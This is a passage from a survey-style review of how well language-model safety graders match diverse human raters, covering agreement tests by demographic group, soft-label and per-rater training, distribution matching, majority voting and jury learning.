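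The researchers calculated the correlation between GPT-4's ratings and the average rating of each of ten groups, defined by race and gender. To see which differences could be due to chance, they ran a permutation test like the one in GRASP, shuffling the demographic labels 5,000 times. For each group, they took the range that contained 99% of the shuffled results, a strict standard chosen because they were making ten comparisons. The real correlation fell inside this range for every group.

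But the ranges were wide. For Latine women the range ran from 0.44 to 0.64, so the test could detect a difference only if GPT-4's correlation with that group fell below 0.44 or rose above 0.64. If the estimates follow a bell curve of that width, the test would detect a true shortfall of 0.05 about one time in ten, and a shortfall of 0.10 about half the time. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the whole pool was 0.08, and the test would probably have missed a difference of that size between two groups of raters. The null result therefore does not mean that GPT-4 matched every group equally well, and Movva and colleagues say that settling the question will take a larger dataset.

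The study gives firmer evidence that race and gender are poor predictors of how well an individual rater agrees with GPT-4. The standard deviation of raters' correlations with GPT-4 was 0.107 across the whole pool. Within the ten groups, it ranged from 0.075 for Latine women to 0.132 for Asian men. If group membership explained much of the variation, raters within each group would vary less than this.

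In a last experiment, the researchers gave GPT-4 a conversation and the names of two racial groups, and asked which group had rated the conversation more unsafe. They compared White raters with Black, Asian and Latine raters in turn. GPT-4's answers had almost no correlation with the real differences. These differences are noisy because each racial group had at most a few dozen raters, so even a perfect predictor would have had a correlation well below 1. Still, a model that could predict these disagreements well should have had a positive correlation in at least one of the three comparisons. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current graders.

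### Replacing one rater with a grader

A developer who wants to use a grader in place of people needs to know whether it fits into a panel about as well as another person would. In *ALTRA-TEST*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) propose a statistical test of this, the AltRA-Test, and apply it to 18 language models and 20 datasets, including DICES-350.

The test works as follows:

1. For each output, draw three human ratings at random. Together, these form the human panels.
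2. In each panel, replace one of the three ratings, chosen at random, with the grader's verdict. These are the mixed panels.
3. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for all the human panels (R_h) and for all the mixed panels (R_m). The difference R_m − R_h shows whether the grader raised or lowered agreement.
4. Repeat the process many times (300 in the experiments on real data), each time drawing a fresh sample of outputs and fresh panels. This procedure is a bootstrap, and the spread of its results shows how much the difference depends on which outputs and ratings happened to be drawn.

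Language models are cheaper than people, so the test tolerates a small loss of agreement. The size of the tolerated loss, or margin, is

ε = c · (k_c / k) · (1 − R_h)

where k is the number of ratings in a panel and k_c is the panel size for which the researchers set the constant c. With the default c of 0.1 and panels of three, the grader may increase the raters' disagreement, 1 − R_h, by at most a tenth. The term k_c / k shrinks the margin for larger panels, because swapping one rating in ten has less effect than swapping one in three. The grader passes if R_m − R_h + ε is above zero in about 95% of the repetitions.

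For the whole DICES-350 pool, R_h is 0.20, so the disagreement is 0.80. With a margin of 0.08, agreement in the mixed panels can fall as low as 0.12, provided the result is stable enough across repetitions.

The researchers checked the test on simulated data, in which they set whether the grader was more or less accurate than the simulated raters. With 200 items, the test accepted 98% of the graders that were better than the raters and about 1% of those that were worse. They also tried it on a set of photographs with known labels, and its result matched the models' accuracy relative to people in 44 of 45 cases. The test therefore works when a correct answer exists, but safety ratings often have no single correct answer, so Omar and colleagues ran a further simulation for that case.

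In this simulation, raters belonged to either a larger or a smaller group, each with its own correct answer for every item. A grader that followed the larger group usually passed, but one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated the pool, even if it made fewer mistakes than the human raters. A pooled test therefore rewards a grader for agreeing with the majority. To check whether a grader suits each group, the researchers recommend a "group-wise variant", which runs the test separately within each group and draws every panel from that group's ratings only.

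### Four graders and thirteen groups

Omar and colleagues divided the 123 raters of DICES-350 into 13 groups by age, education, gender and race, so each rater belongs to four groups. They tested each language model with the prompting technique that suited it best. With the raters pooled, Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro and Gemma-3-12B passed, as did OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra. Only Gemma-3-12B, a fairly small model with openly available weights, also passed in all 13 groups. Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.6-Terra failed only among Latine raters (the paper's term is Latinx), and GPT-5.6-Luna failed among Latine raters and in two other groups. In each of these failures, the test statistic was only slightly below zero.

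Omar and colleagues conclude that the group-wise test exposes a misalignment with one group that the pooled test averages out. They may be right, but the evidence is weaker than the pattern of passes and failures suggests. Failing the test means only that the data did not show the loss of agreement to be within the margin, not that the loss exceeded it. The researchers also did not test whether any model agreed significantly less with Latine raters than with the others. A model can narrowly pass for one group and narrowly fail for another when its levels of agreement with them are almost identical.

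The test is also harder to pass in some groups than in others. Omar and colleagues derive how much agreement changes when a grader joins a panel. If the grader uses "safe" and "unsafe" in the same proportions as the raters do, their result can be written as

R_m − R_h = (2 / k) · (A − R_h)

where A is the agreement between the grader and the group's members, corrected for chance. With panels of three and the default margin, the grader stays within the margin if A is greater than R_h − 0.15(1 − R_h). The required value of A is therefore much higher in a group whose members agree with one another:

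| Raters | Agreement inside the group (R_h) | Lowest agreement with the grader that stays within the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Latine | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Black | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Whole pool | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Asian | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| White | 0.14 | 0.01 |

Sampling uncertainty, which the right-hand column leaves out, raises the passing threshold for every group. Even so, a grader could come close to passing among White raters while agreeing with them hardly more than chance would produce. Latine raters agree with one another more than any of the other 12 groups do, so their threshold is the highest, and a grader that agreed equally well with every group would be most likely to fail among them. The threshold cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.6-Terra passed among Black raters, whose threshold is almost as high. But with results this close to the threshold, the data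 are not enough to separate its effect from a real difference in how the models treat Latine and Black raters.

The passes should be read with the same caution, because Omar and colleagues advise using the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, and eight of the 13 groups fall below that. In their simulations, a grader that answered at random never passed when human agreement was above 0.1, so a pass at 0.14 or 0.17 is still somewhat informative, but it is weak evidence that the grader judges safety as the group does.

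Some of the difference in agreement may come from careless rating. Omar and colleagues kept the 19 raters whom Aroyo and colleagues had excluded. None of the 19 were Latine, so careless ratings may have lowered agreement in the other groups, which would make the test easier to pass for those groups.

Running many tests creates another difficulty. If a grader has a 0.9 chance of passing in each of 13 groups and the tests are independent, its chance of passing all of them is 0.9 to the power of 13, or about 25%. On average, one in four such graders would pass in every group, as one did here. The figure of 0.9 also fits the data well, because the four models failed five of their 52 group tests. The calculation is only rough because the groups overlap. A grader that passes among women is more likely to pass among college graduates too, so its chance of passing in every group is higher than 25%.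 Still, a developer might see just one of four models pass in every group even if all four were equally good. The three failures among Latine raters also aren't three separate findings, because the same 22 people supplied the ratings each time.

A rule that a grader must pass in every group will probably reject a grader that is bad for one group, but it also rejects more good graders as the number of groups grows. A developer can limit this problem by choosing the groups that matter before testing and collecting more outputs or ratings for each group.

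The choice of prompt could also change the results. With no examples in its prompt, Gemini-3.1-Pro lowered agreement in the pooled panels from 0.20 to 0.14, but with five examples it left agreement at 0.20. A model that narrowly misses the threshold might pass with a different prompt. The four pooled passes are also slightly less certain than they look, because each model was judged on the best of several prompts.

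### When more than one rating is reasonable

Movva and colleagues and Omar and colleagues both take the recorded ratings as the standard. But a rating may poorly reflect the rater's view if the form allows only one answer and the rater considers two reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affects the choice of a grader.

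They distinguish forced-choice ratings, where the rater picks one option, from response sets, where the rater marks every option that could reasonably apply. In a response set, someone who can see a case for both "safe" and "unsafe" marks both. The researchers prove that, even if raters never make mistakes, forced-choice ratings are not enough to infer the response sets unless the form has a separate option for each possible set. A yes-or-no question would need a third option, such as "maybe", with an instruction to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable.

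Forced-choice ratings can hide differences between rater groups. In an invented example, four people in each of two groups of ten choose "unsafe" and six choose "safe". In the first group, all six consider "safe" the only reasonable answer. In the second, three of the six think either answer is reasonable. Forced choice gives an "unsafe" share of 0.4 in both groups. With response sets, where raters select every answer they consider reasonable, the share who accept "unsafe" is 0.4 in the first group and 0.7 in the second. A developer who withholds outputs that most raters accept as "unsafe" would therefore withhold this one based on the second group's ratings but not the first's.

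Guerdan and colleagues describe recorded ratings as the product of three things: the set of answers each rater would stand by after careful thought, the errors raters make in identifying that set, and the way they pick one answer from it. This last step causes the most trouble when people and graders pick differently. If people tend to choose "unsafe" when they find either answer acceptable, and a grader tends to choose "safe", the two will seem to disagree even though they accept the same answers. In simulations of such cases, the usual comparison with a majority label was an unreliable way to choose a grader. Careless errors affected the choice less because every grader was compared with the same human ratings, so the errors tended to lower all the graders' scores together.

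The researchers then compared five commercial language models on Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. They treated the comments as if a model had produced them. Nobody had collected response sets for this dataset, so the researchers varied an assumption: the probability, β, that a rater who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". For each value of β, they calculated how often each grader would make the same decision as the raters about whether to allow or suppress a comment. The results for two of the models were:

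| Value of β | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 66% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 68% | 52% |
| 0.3 | 55% | 84% |
| 0.4 | 42% | 100% |

Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranks highest on agreement with the majority label throughout. But if raters were often willing to accept "toxic" as a second answer, Mistral Small would have made far more decisions that they could support. Its results resemble those of a grader that flags nearly every comment, which would score very badly when few comments count as toxic and almost perfectly when all of them do. The table is therefore better evidence that the ranking depends on how undecided raters are counted than that Mistral Small is a good grader.

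The ranking also depended on the measure. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of distance between two distributions, gives different values depending on which distribution comes first. With β at 0, measuring from the grader to the raters selected Claude Sonnet 3.5, and measuring from the raters to the grader selected Mistral Small. Reports of a grader's distance from each group's ratings should therefore state the direction.

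The first version of the study found that standard methods could select a grader that performed up to 34% worse than the one the alternatives selected. The published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), extends the comparison to 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models and reports a gap of up to 31% between graders chosen with forced-choice ratings and those chosen with response sets. The larger experiment is stronger evidence that the problem extends beyond one toxicity dataset.

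In Guerdan and colleagues' model, everyone who is torn between the same answers on the same output has the same chance of picking each one, but rater groups may differ in this. If members of one group usually answer "unsafe" when they are torn and members of another usually answer "safe", forced choice will show a gap between the groups even when they accept the same answers, and a grader will appear to favour one of them. A developer could check for this by collecting response sets from each group on a sample of the outputs on which the groups disagree. Raters for DICES could answer "unsure", which helps a little, but a rater may be unsure because they lack information rather than because both answers seem reasonable.

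In the simulations, decisions based on one rating per item differed from those of the full population on about 30% of items. Moving from one rating to three improved the choice of grader more than any other change tested. Comparing groups this way would require several ratings from each group on every output, which few safety datasets have.

### Image classifiers and reward models

The evidence on trained classifiers is less direct. Rastogi and colleagues compared two image classifiers, ShieldGemma and LlavaGuard, with the diverse raters of DIVE, and both classifiers had high miss rates on bias. Bias was also the topic that most divided the DIVE panels by ethnicity, so it is reasonable to expect these classifiers to agree less with the groups that flagged more of it. But a high miss rate against the whole pool doesn't establish this, because the missed images could be ones that every group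 found harmful. Testing it would require calculating the miss rate separately for each group and comparing it with how often individual members of the group miss the same images. The cause of the misses also matters, because if a classifier's policy has no category for bias, adding one might help every group, while reweighting the raters would do little.

Research on whether reward models agree with different groups has mostly looked at opinions. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compares the answers that reward models score highly with the views of different demographic groups on controversial topics, and finds that the models are poorly aligned with several of the groups. To make this comparison, a researcher can score every possible answer to a survey question, convert the scores into shares that add up to one, and measure how far these are from the group's own answers. A safety verdict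 is a different kind of judgement from an opinion. Two people with opposite views on immigration may agree that a particular threat against immigrants is unsafe, and a reward model that gives higher scores to one person's political views may still score the threat correctly. The opinion studies give researchers a reason to test reward models on safety ratings from different groups, but researchers cannot use them to predict the result.

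### Graders that agree with one another

Testing a grader against people is expensive, so developers may want to check it against other language models instead. In the 2026 study of six models as graders, how much their verdicts conflicted depended on the safety criterion and the category of harm. These conflicts are informative even without human ratings, because if one grader rates an output safe and another rates it unsafe, at least one of them contradicts the majority of any group that has a clear majority. Developers can use such conflicts to decide which outputs to send to human raters first.

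Agreement between graders is much less informative. Three graders could all answer "safe" on the third output of the worked example and still match only 20% of the ratings from group B. Language models have often learned from similar text and human feedback, so they may well have similar tendencies. If several graders accept medical or legal advice from chatbots as readily as GPT-4 did, they will all pass the outputs that most DICES raters objected to. Adding more graders of the same kind would make the verdict more consistent without bringing it closer to the raters' judgments.

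Omar and colleagues point out a related limit of comparing graders with people, which is that the comparison cannot detect errors that the grader and the raters share. But human ratings can reveal errors common to all the graders, which a comparison among graders would miss. In one of the 20 datasets in their study, raters judged the intensity of loneliness expressed in a text. The three human raters agreed closely, with an alpha of 0.90, but under the default prompt, replacing one of them with any of 11 language models cut agreement to 0.61 or less.

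## How can a grader learn from disagreement instead of a majority label?

The simplest way to learn from disagreement is to train the grader on a soft label, the share of raters who called an output unsafe, although this leaves out which raters disagreed. Researchers have also built networks that predict each rater's label separately, and adjusted language models so that their scores match the spread of human ratings. Most of the evidence comes from hate speech, emotion and text-quality data, and very little from safety graders.

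### Training on the share of raters

Majority labels and soft labels can use the same loss. If the grader gives output x a score f(x) between 0 and 1, and the training target is t(x), the cross-entropy is

ℓ = −[ t(x) · log f(x) + (1 − t(x)) · log(1 − f(x)) ]

A majority label sets t(x) to 0 or 1, so one of the two terms disappears. A soft label sets t(x) to the pooled share q(x), so both terms remain whenever raters disagree.

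On the third output of the worked example, 40 of 100 raters answered "unsafe". The majority target is 0, so the loss keeps falling as the score approaches 0. With the soft target of 0.40, the loss is lowest at a score of 0.40. A score of 0.05 has a loss of only 0.05 against the majority target, but 1.23 against the soft target, where the minimum is 0.67.

With fewer raters, the majority label is less predictable. Suppose a dataset has many outputs like this one, each rated by five people from a population in which 40% would object. The majority label will be "unsafe" for about 32% of these outputs, so a grader that cannot tell them apart will learn a score of about 0.32. The soft labels are noisy too, because the share of five raters who object can only be a multiple of 0.2, but they average 0.40, so a grader trained on them will learn a score of about 0.40.

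A soft-label grader is calibrated if, on average, 40% of raters object to the outputs it scores 0.40. A user can then read the score as the chance that a randomly chosen rater from the same pool would call such an output unsafe. This is different from confidence in the majority label. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an item on which 60% of people choose one label and 40% the other. A model that predicts the majority label with 100% confidence has no calibration error, but its score doesn't show that 40% of people chose the other label.

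Even a calibrated score of 0.40 does not show which group objected. In the worked example, where group A supplies 80% of the ratings and group B 20%, the pooled share is 0.40 if half of A and nobody in B objects, or if a quarter of A and everyone in B does. A's share must therefore be between 25% and 50%, but B's could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Calibration also holds only on average across outputs, so if the grader cannot tell them apart, the outputs it scores at 0.40 may include some that nearly everyone accepts and others that most people reject.

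Wróbel and colleagues used this loss to train Bielik Guard, their Polish safety classifier, on texts with seven or eight ratings each. They also tried mean squared error, which penalises the squared gap between score and share, and found that cross-entropy worked better. On 4,590 held-out texts, the larger model's scores had a root-mean-square error of about 12 percentage points. The team also calculated F1 on the yes-or-no labels used for evaluation. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged texts that belong to a category) with recall (the share of the category's texts that the classifier flags), and it ranged from 0.67 for hate to 0.92 for sexual content.

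The weak result for hate may come partly from mismatched cut-offs, which were 60% for the share of raters who called a text hateful but 0.5 for the classifier's score. If four of seven raters call a text hateful, the ideal score is 0.57, which the evaluation counts as a false alarm. The published comparisons are with other safety classifiers, not with the same model trained on majority labels, so they show that a safety classifier can learn from soft labels but not that soft labels improve its performance.

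### A separate prediction for each rater

To keep track of who disagrees, a developer can train a network to predict every rater's answer. The usual design goes back to Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, and works as follows:

1. A shared encoder, in this case the language model BERT, turns a text x into a list of 768 numbers.
2. Each rater r has a "head", a small layer that turns those numbers into a probability f_r(x) that this rater would answer "yes".
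3. The loss for a text is Σ ℓ(f_r(x), y_r(x)), summed only over the raters who labelled it. This is called a masked loss, because missing ratings contribute nothing.
4. If the user needs a single label, the network takes the majority vote of all the heads.

Every rating helps to train the encoder, so each head benefits from texts that its own rater never saw. The researchers tested the design on the Gab Hate Corpus, 27,665 social media posts labelled for hate speech by 18 raters, with about three raters per post. They measured how well each model predicted the majority label:

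| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 49.5% | 68.8% | 57.3% |
| Separate model for each rater | 64.0% | 46.1% | 53.5% |
| Shared encoder with a head for each rater | 59.0% | 60.0% | 59.5% |

The separate models did worst, probably because some raters had labelled too few posts to train a whole model. The network with heads had the highest F1 and took about 22 minutes to train, compared with 20 for the majority-label model. But its recall was nearly 9 points lower, so it missed more of the hateful posts. All the raters who labelled one post endorsing Nazism called it hateful, but only 44% of the heads classified it that way. A developer who considers missed violations worse than false alarms might prefer the majority-label model, or lower the threshold so that fewer than half of the heads are enough to flag an output.

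A second dataset contained Reddit posts that 82 raters had labelled for six emotions. The heads improved F1 on only two of the emotions. After the researchers removed 29 raters with few labels, the heads did better on four, but the ranges of the results still overlapped. Some emotions were so rare that many heads had almost no positive examples to learn from.

This would be less of a problem in DICES-350, the set of 350 chatbot conversations, because about a third of the ratings are "unsafe" and a typical rater gave more than 100 "unsafe" ratings. Bielik Guard's volunteers averaged only about 40 ratings of any kind, so a separate model head for each volunteer would be impractical.

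The spread between heads can also measure uncertainty. If a share p of the heads answers "hateful", the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0 when they all agree and 0.25 when they split evenly. On the Gab posts, this variance tracked human disagreement better than two standard uncertainty estimates did. It averaged 0.17 when the network predicted the majority label incorrectly and 0.05 when it predicted it correctly, so the variance could help a developer choose outputs for human review. But a network trained to predict disagreement directly did about as well, so a developer who only needs to know how divided raters are does not need separate heads.

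The advantage of heads is that a developer can combine them by rater group. In the worked example, averaging group A's 80 heads and group B's 20 heads separately would recover shares of 0.3 and 0.8 if each head were accurate. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest adapting predictions to different value systems in a similar way, but they do not test this in their experiments. Heads also cover only people who supplied training ratings, whereas a model that takes a rater's group as input can make predictions about other people.

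*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) proposes clustering raters who tend to agree and making one set of predictions for each cluster. It reports that this gave better results on several subjective tasks than either majority labels or a separate model for each rater, and took less computation than the separate models. A cluster also provides more ratings to train on than a single rater does. The clusters need not match any demographic group, however, so a developer would still have to check how well the predictions fit each group.

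### Matching a language model's scores to human ratings

A prompted language model assigns a probability to each possible verdict, but it often puts nearly all of the probability on one of them, even when people are divided. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, fine-tuned language models to bring these probabilities closer to the shares of human raters who chose each answer. Their loss combines two parts:

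λ · KL(p ‖ f) + (1 − λ) · CE(m, f)

Here p is the distribution of human ratings, f is the grader's distribution and m is the majority label. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured from the raters to the grader, and CE is cross-entropy. For a given p, KL(p ‖ f) differs from the soft-label cross-entropy by an amount that does not depend on the grader, so minimising one also minimises the other. Using the combined loss is therefore equivalent to training on a weighted average of the soft label and the majority label. With λ at 0.8, the value the researchers chose for their later tests, the target for output 3 would be 0.32 instead of 0.40. They kept the majority label in the loss because it made training more stable.

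Shares based on a few raters are only estimates, so the method also includes adversarial training. At each step, it searches for the distribution close to p that the grader currently fits worst, and trains the grader on it.

The researchers used two datasets in which people judge the logical relation between sentences (SNLI and MNLI), one of ratings of summaries (SummEval) and one of preferences between chatbot answers (MT-Bench). None of them is about safety. The results for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with openly available weights, were:

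| Dataset | Divergence, untrained | Divergence, majority labels | Divergence, full method | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.08 | 0.72 | 0.31 | 92.6% | 93.0% |
| MNLI | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| SummEval | 4.94 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| MT-Bench | 3.36 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 63.0% | 63.6% |

Lower divergence means a closer match to the human ratings. Accuracy against the majority label barely changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would miss the improvement. Most of the gain came from training on the distribution of human ratings. On MNLI, divergence rose from 0.23 to 0.78 when the researchers removed that part of the loss, but only to 0.25 when they removed the adversarial step.

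Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, leave the language model's weights unchanged and adjust its internal state while it processes an output. Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. The method adds a correction to the hidden state h at one layer:

h′ = h + c · V · a(x)

V contains a few directions in which the hidden state can move, a(x) sets how far it moves in each direction for output x, and c sets the overall strength. A small added layer calculates a(x) from the original hidden state and the grader's original scores, so the method needs no human ratings after training. The remaining layers then process h′ as usual and produce new probabilities.

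The correction learns from individual ratings, using cross-entropy loss for unordered categories and the ranked probability score for ordered scales. The ranked probability score penalizes predictions more the further they are from the rating. If a rater chooses 5 on a five-point scale, a grader that is certain of 4 receives a penalty of 1, and a grader that is certain of 1 receives a penalty of 4. Cross-entropy would penalize both equally. The ranked score would therefore suit data like DIVE, in which raters scored the harm of generated images on five-point scales.

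Lyu and colleagues tested the method on 14 benchmarks covering areas such as summaries, dialogue, helpfulness and moral judgements about anecdotes, but not safety. They measured fit with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and about 0.83 when they do not overlap. The averages for Qwen2.5-7B were:

| Method | Distance from human ratings |
|---|---|
| Unmodified grader | 0.565 |
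| Best method that only adjusts the output scores | 0.377 |
| Human-Residual Steering | 0.352 |
| Fine-tuning based on Chen and colleagues' method | 0.338 |

Human-Residual Steering came closer to the human ratings than the best score adjustment on 13 of the 14 benchmarks, and trained about 88 times fewer parameters than fine-tuning. But adjusting the output scores alone achieved almost nine-tenths of the improvement, which matters to developers who use a commercial model and cannot change its hidden states. The researchers warn that a correction learned on one benchmark transferred poorly to others and that steering made some accurate predictions worse. To use steering in a safety grader, a developer would probably need to train it on safety outputs with several ratings each.

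Both methods target the pooled distribution, so a grader that matched it perfectly would still give output 3 a score of 0.40. A developer could target one group's ratings instead, but neither study tests this.

### Asking a language model how divided people are

Many datasets have only one rating per output. For these, a developer could ask a language model what share of people would call the output unsafe. Ni and colleagues compared 60 ways of doing this on hate speech, emotions in Reddit posts and preferences between chatbot answers. They varied the model's size, the prompt and the kind of reasoning, among other things.

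The evaluation used two measures because either can mislead on its own. The first is the correlation between the predicted and actual variance of the ratings, which shows whether the model can separate contested items from clear ones. It cannot distinguish a 0.2 share of raters choosing a label from a 0.8 share, because both give the same variance. The second is the average gap between the predicted and actual shares.

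Asking a model what share of raters would choose a label gave a better estimate of their disagreement than asking it ten times for the most likely label and counting the answers. On contested items, the stated share was closer to the human ratings in 98% of comparisons. Repeated verdicts from a grader are therefore a poor guide to how divided people are, although they predicted the majority label better.

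The effect of reasoning depended on how developers had trained the model. DeepSeek-R1 and its smaller versions learned to produce long reasoning from tasks with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics. On contested items, they came closer to the human share than conventional models in only 18% of comparisons, and making them reason for longer did not reliably help. Conventional models did better with step-by-step reasoning in 70% of comparisons. This suggests that the training was more of a problem than the reasoning. In 85% of the cases the researchers read closely, the reasoning models reasoned as if everyone would apply the labelling guidelines in the same way, while the conventional models took people's different backgrounds into account.

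None of these approaches predicted well how raters split on contested items. The researchers chose items on which between a third and half of the raters were in the minority, so a rule that always answered 50% would be wrong by at most 17 percentage points. Every type of model had a larger average error than this on every dataset. On the hate speech posts, the average error was 21 points for conventional models with step-by-step reasoning and 22 for reasoning models. The fixed rule would be useless on ordinary items, but the comparison shows that the models' answers contained little information about the exact split.

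Small classifiers trained on thousands of human ratings often did better than language models. On a random sample of the hate speech posts, the best classifier had an average error of 11.5 points, compared with 13.5 for the best language model. On contested posts, the language model did better, with an error of 17 points compared with 25 for the classifier. The language models in the study are older than those developers now use as graders, so these results are mainly a reason to test current models the same way.

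### Disagreement in the training of other models

Developers can also use safety ratings to train the models that graders evaluate. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (AAAI 2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested whether the way disagreement is handled affects the result. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate 1,761 chatbot responses to prompts about gender, with about three raters per response. They then prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and fine-tuned seven models on each version, using a method that learns directly from preferences between outputs.

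| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All individual ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating, rounded | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only ratings on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

The changes are relative to the same models without fine-tuning. The reduction from keeping all the ratings was roughly 53% larger than the one from majority voting. The 53% figure describes the text that the fine-tuned models produced, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human experts 85% of the time. It does not show that a grader trained on all the ratings would be more accurate or match any rater group better.

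The table is also stronger evidence against majority voting than for preserving disagreement. Averaging worked almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it hides disagreement (ratings of 1 and 5 have the same average as two ratings of 3). With about three raters and a five-point scale, many responses have no majority rating, which may have put majority voting at a disadvantage. The poor result for unanimous ratings may be due to a lack of data, because raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the responses.

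Ali and colleagues also found that models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic outputs than models trained on men's, but the difference was 0.035, less than half the difference between keeping all ratings and taking a majority vote.

### When majority voting works

Majority voting is well justified when every output has one correct label and raters make independent mistakes. If each rater is wrong 30% of the time, the majority of five raters is wrong only about 16% of the time, and adding raters reduces the error further. Under these conditions, disagreement is just noise, and a grader that reproduced it would give uncertain scores to outputs with a clear answer.

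Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2026), in *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, work out when no other way of combining the votes could do better. In the simplest case, there are two labels and every rater has the same error rate e, which is below one half and is the same for safe and unsafe outputs. If ν is the share of outputs that are truly unsafe, majority voting is optimal exactly when

e < ν < 1 − e

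If half of the outputs are unsafe, the majority label is the best single guess for any raters who do better than chance, but it can be the wrong guess when violations are rare. Suppose 10% of outputs are unsafe, raters are wrong 20% of the time, and two of three raters call an output unsafe. Before the vote, the odds that it is unsafe are 1 to 9. The "safe" vote cancels one "unsafe" vote, and the remaining "unsafe" vote multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4. The odds are now 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%, so "safe" is the better guess even though most raters said "unsafe". This calculation treats a missed violation and a false alarm as equally bad, so a developer who is more worried about missed violations might still flag the output.

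Purificato and colleagues extend the condition to raters who make one kind of error more often than the other, and to some pools with two levels of rater reliability. On a real dataset with evenly balanced labels, majority voting was correct 94.2% of the time, and none of the more complex methods did better. On another, where 78% of the items belonged to one class, majority voting was correct 74.0% of the time. A benchmark method that used the correct labels to estimate the raters' error rates reached 78.4%.

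The assumptions behind this theory can fail for safety ratings even when a correct answer exists. Raters who don't know the same relevant fact, such as Singapore's ban on e-cigarette imports, will make the same mistake, and adding more raters like them would make the wrong majority more certain.

The assumptions also fail if rater groups apply different standards. If all 100 raters had the same 40% chance of objecting to output 3, the probability that at least 16 of the 20 raters in B would object would be less than 1 in 1,000. The difference between the groups is therefore very unlikely to be random error, and a larger panel with the same mix of groups would reproduce it. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues point out that majority labels can then also become inconsistent, because two texts with the same offensive phrase may go to different raters and receive opposite labels.

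Purificato and colleagues' extension to two kinds of raters does not solve this problem, because it assumes both kinds are trying to identify the same correct label. A method that weights raters by their estimated reliability could reduce B's influence further by treating its disagreement with the majority as error. A developer could reasonably use majority labels for factual questions, such as whether an output reveals a real person's home address, and keep the individual ratings for questions such as whether a joke is demeaning.

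## Can a grader predict how each rater group would judge?

A soft-label grader would need a separate prediction for each group to show that 30% of group A but 80% of group B would object to output 3 of the worked example. Researchers have trained models to make such predictions from raters' recorded attributes, and have prompted language models to answer as members of a group would. Both have had some success on social media comments. The few tests on safety ratings are less encouraging, partly because a rater's group explains little of how that rater judges chatbot outputs.

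### Jury learning

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) proposed that developers choose whose judgement a classifier follows by specifying the make-up of a jury. For example, a developer might specify six women and six men, and the system would then predict that jury's verdict.

To do this, the system must predict how each person in the training data would rate a new text. The design comes from recommender systems, which estimate how a particular viewer would rate a film. It represents the text, the rater and each of the rater's groups as embeddings (lists of numbers), which a network combines into a predicted rating. The group embeddings draw on ratings from everyone in the group, which helps when a rater has labelled few texts, and the rater embedding captures how that person differs from their groups. The separate heads described in the previous section have no group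 information.

The system reaches a verdict as follows:

1. Draw 12 raters at random who fit the chosen composition.
2. Predict each one's rating and take the mean, or the majority vote if the ratings are yes-or-no.
3. Repeat this with many juries and take the median result.

The spread of results across juries shows how much the verdict depends on which raters were drawn. Taking the median also limits the effect of bad predictions about a few raters, but not the effect of an error that affects most of them.

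In the worked example, a jury with ten raters from A and two from B, close to their proportions in the pool, would have an average "unsafe" share of 0.38 on output 3, so the verdict would be "safe". With six raters from each group, the average share would be 0.55. Even if the system predicted every rater correctly, about 52% of juries with this even composition would have an "unsafe" majority, and 27% would tie. Gordon and colleagues also describe a way to find the smallest change in a jury's composition that would reverse its verdict. Here, B would need five of the 12 seats for the average share to exceed one half.

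The researchers trained the system on 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five of about 17,000 people. They measured how far its predictions were from individual ratings of new comments:

| Model | All raters | Asian raters | Black raters | White raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.12 | 0.87 |
| Text, individual raters and groups | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

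The full model was more accurate for every group and nearly closed the gap between Asian and Black raters. Most of the improvement came from information about individual raters. The full model reduced the error from 0.90 to 0.61, while a version given only the raters' groups reduced it to 0.81. The rater embedding, like a separate head, cannot help predict the judgments of a rater who is new to the system.

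On 550 comments with ten ratings each, the full model's prediction of the average rating was off by 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the text-only model. The full model had an advantage in this comparison because it had information about which ten people rated each comment.

In a further study, 18 moderators of online communities designed juries for a fictional platform. The 16 juries the researchers could analyse had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the pool behind the original labels, and they changed 14% of the classifications. Whether the new classifications were better depends on whose judgement ought to count.

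### Predicting the people a text is about

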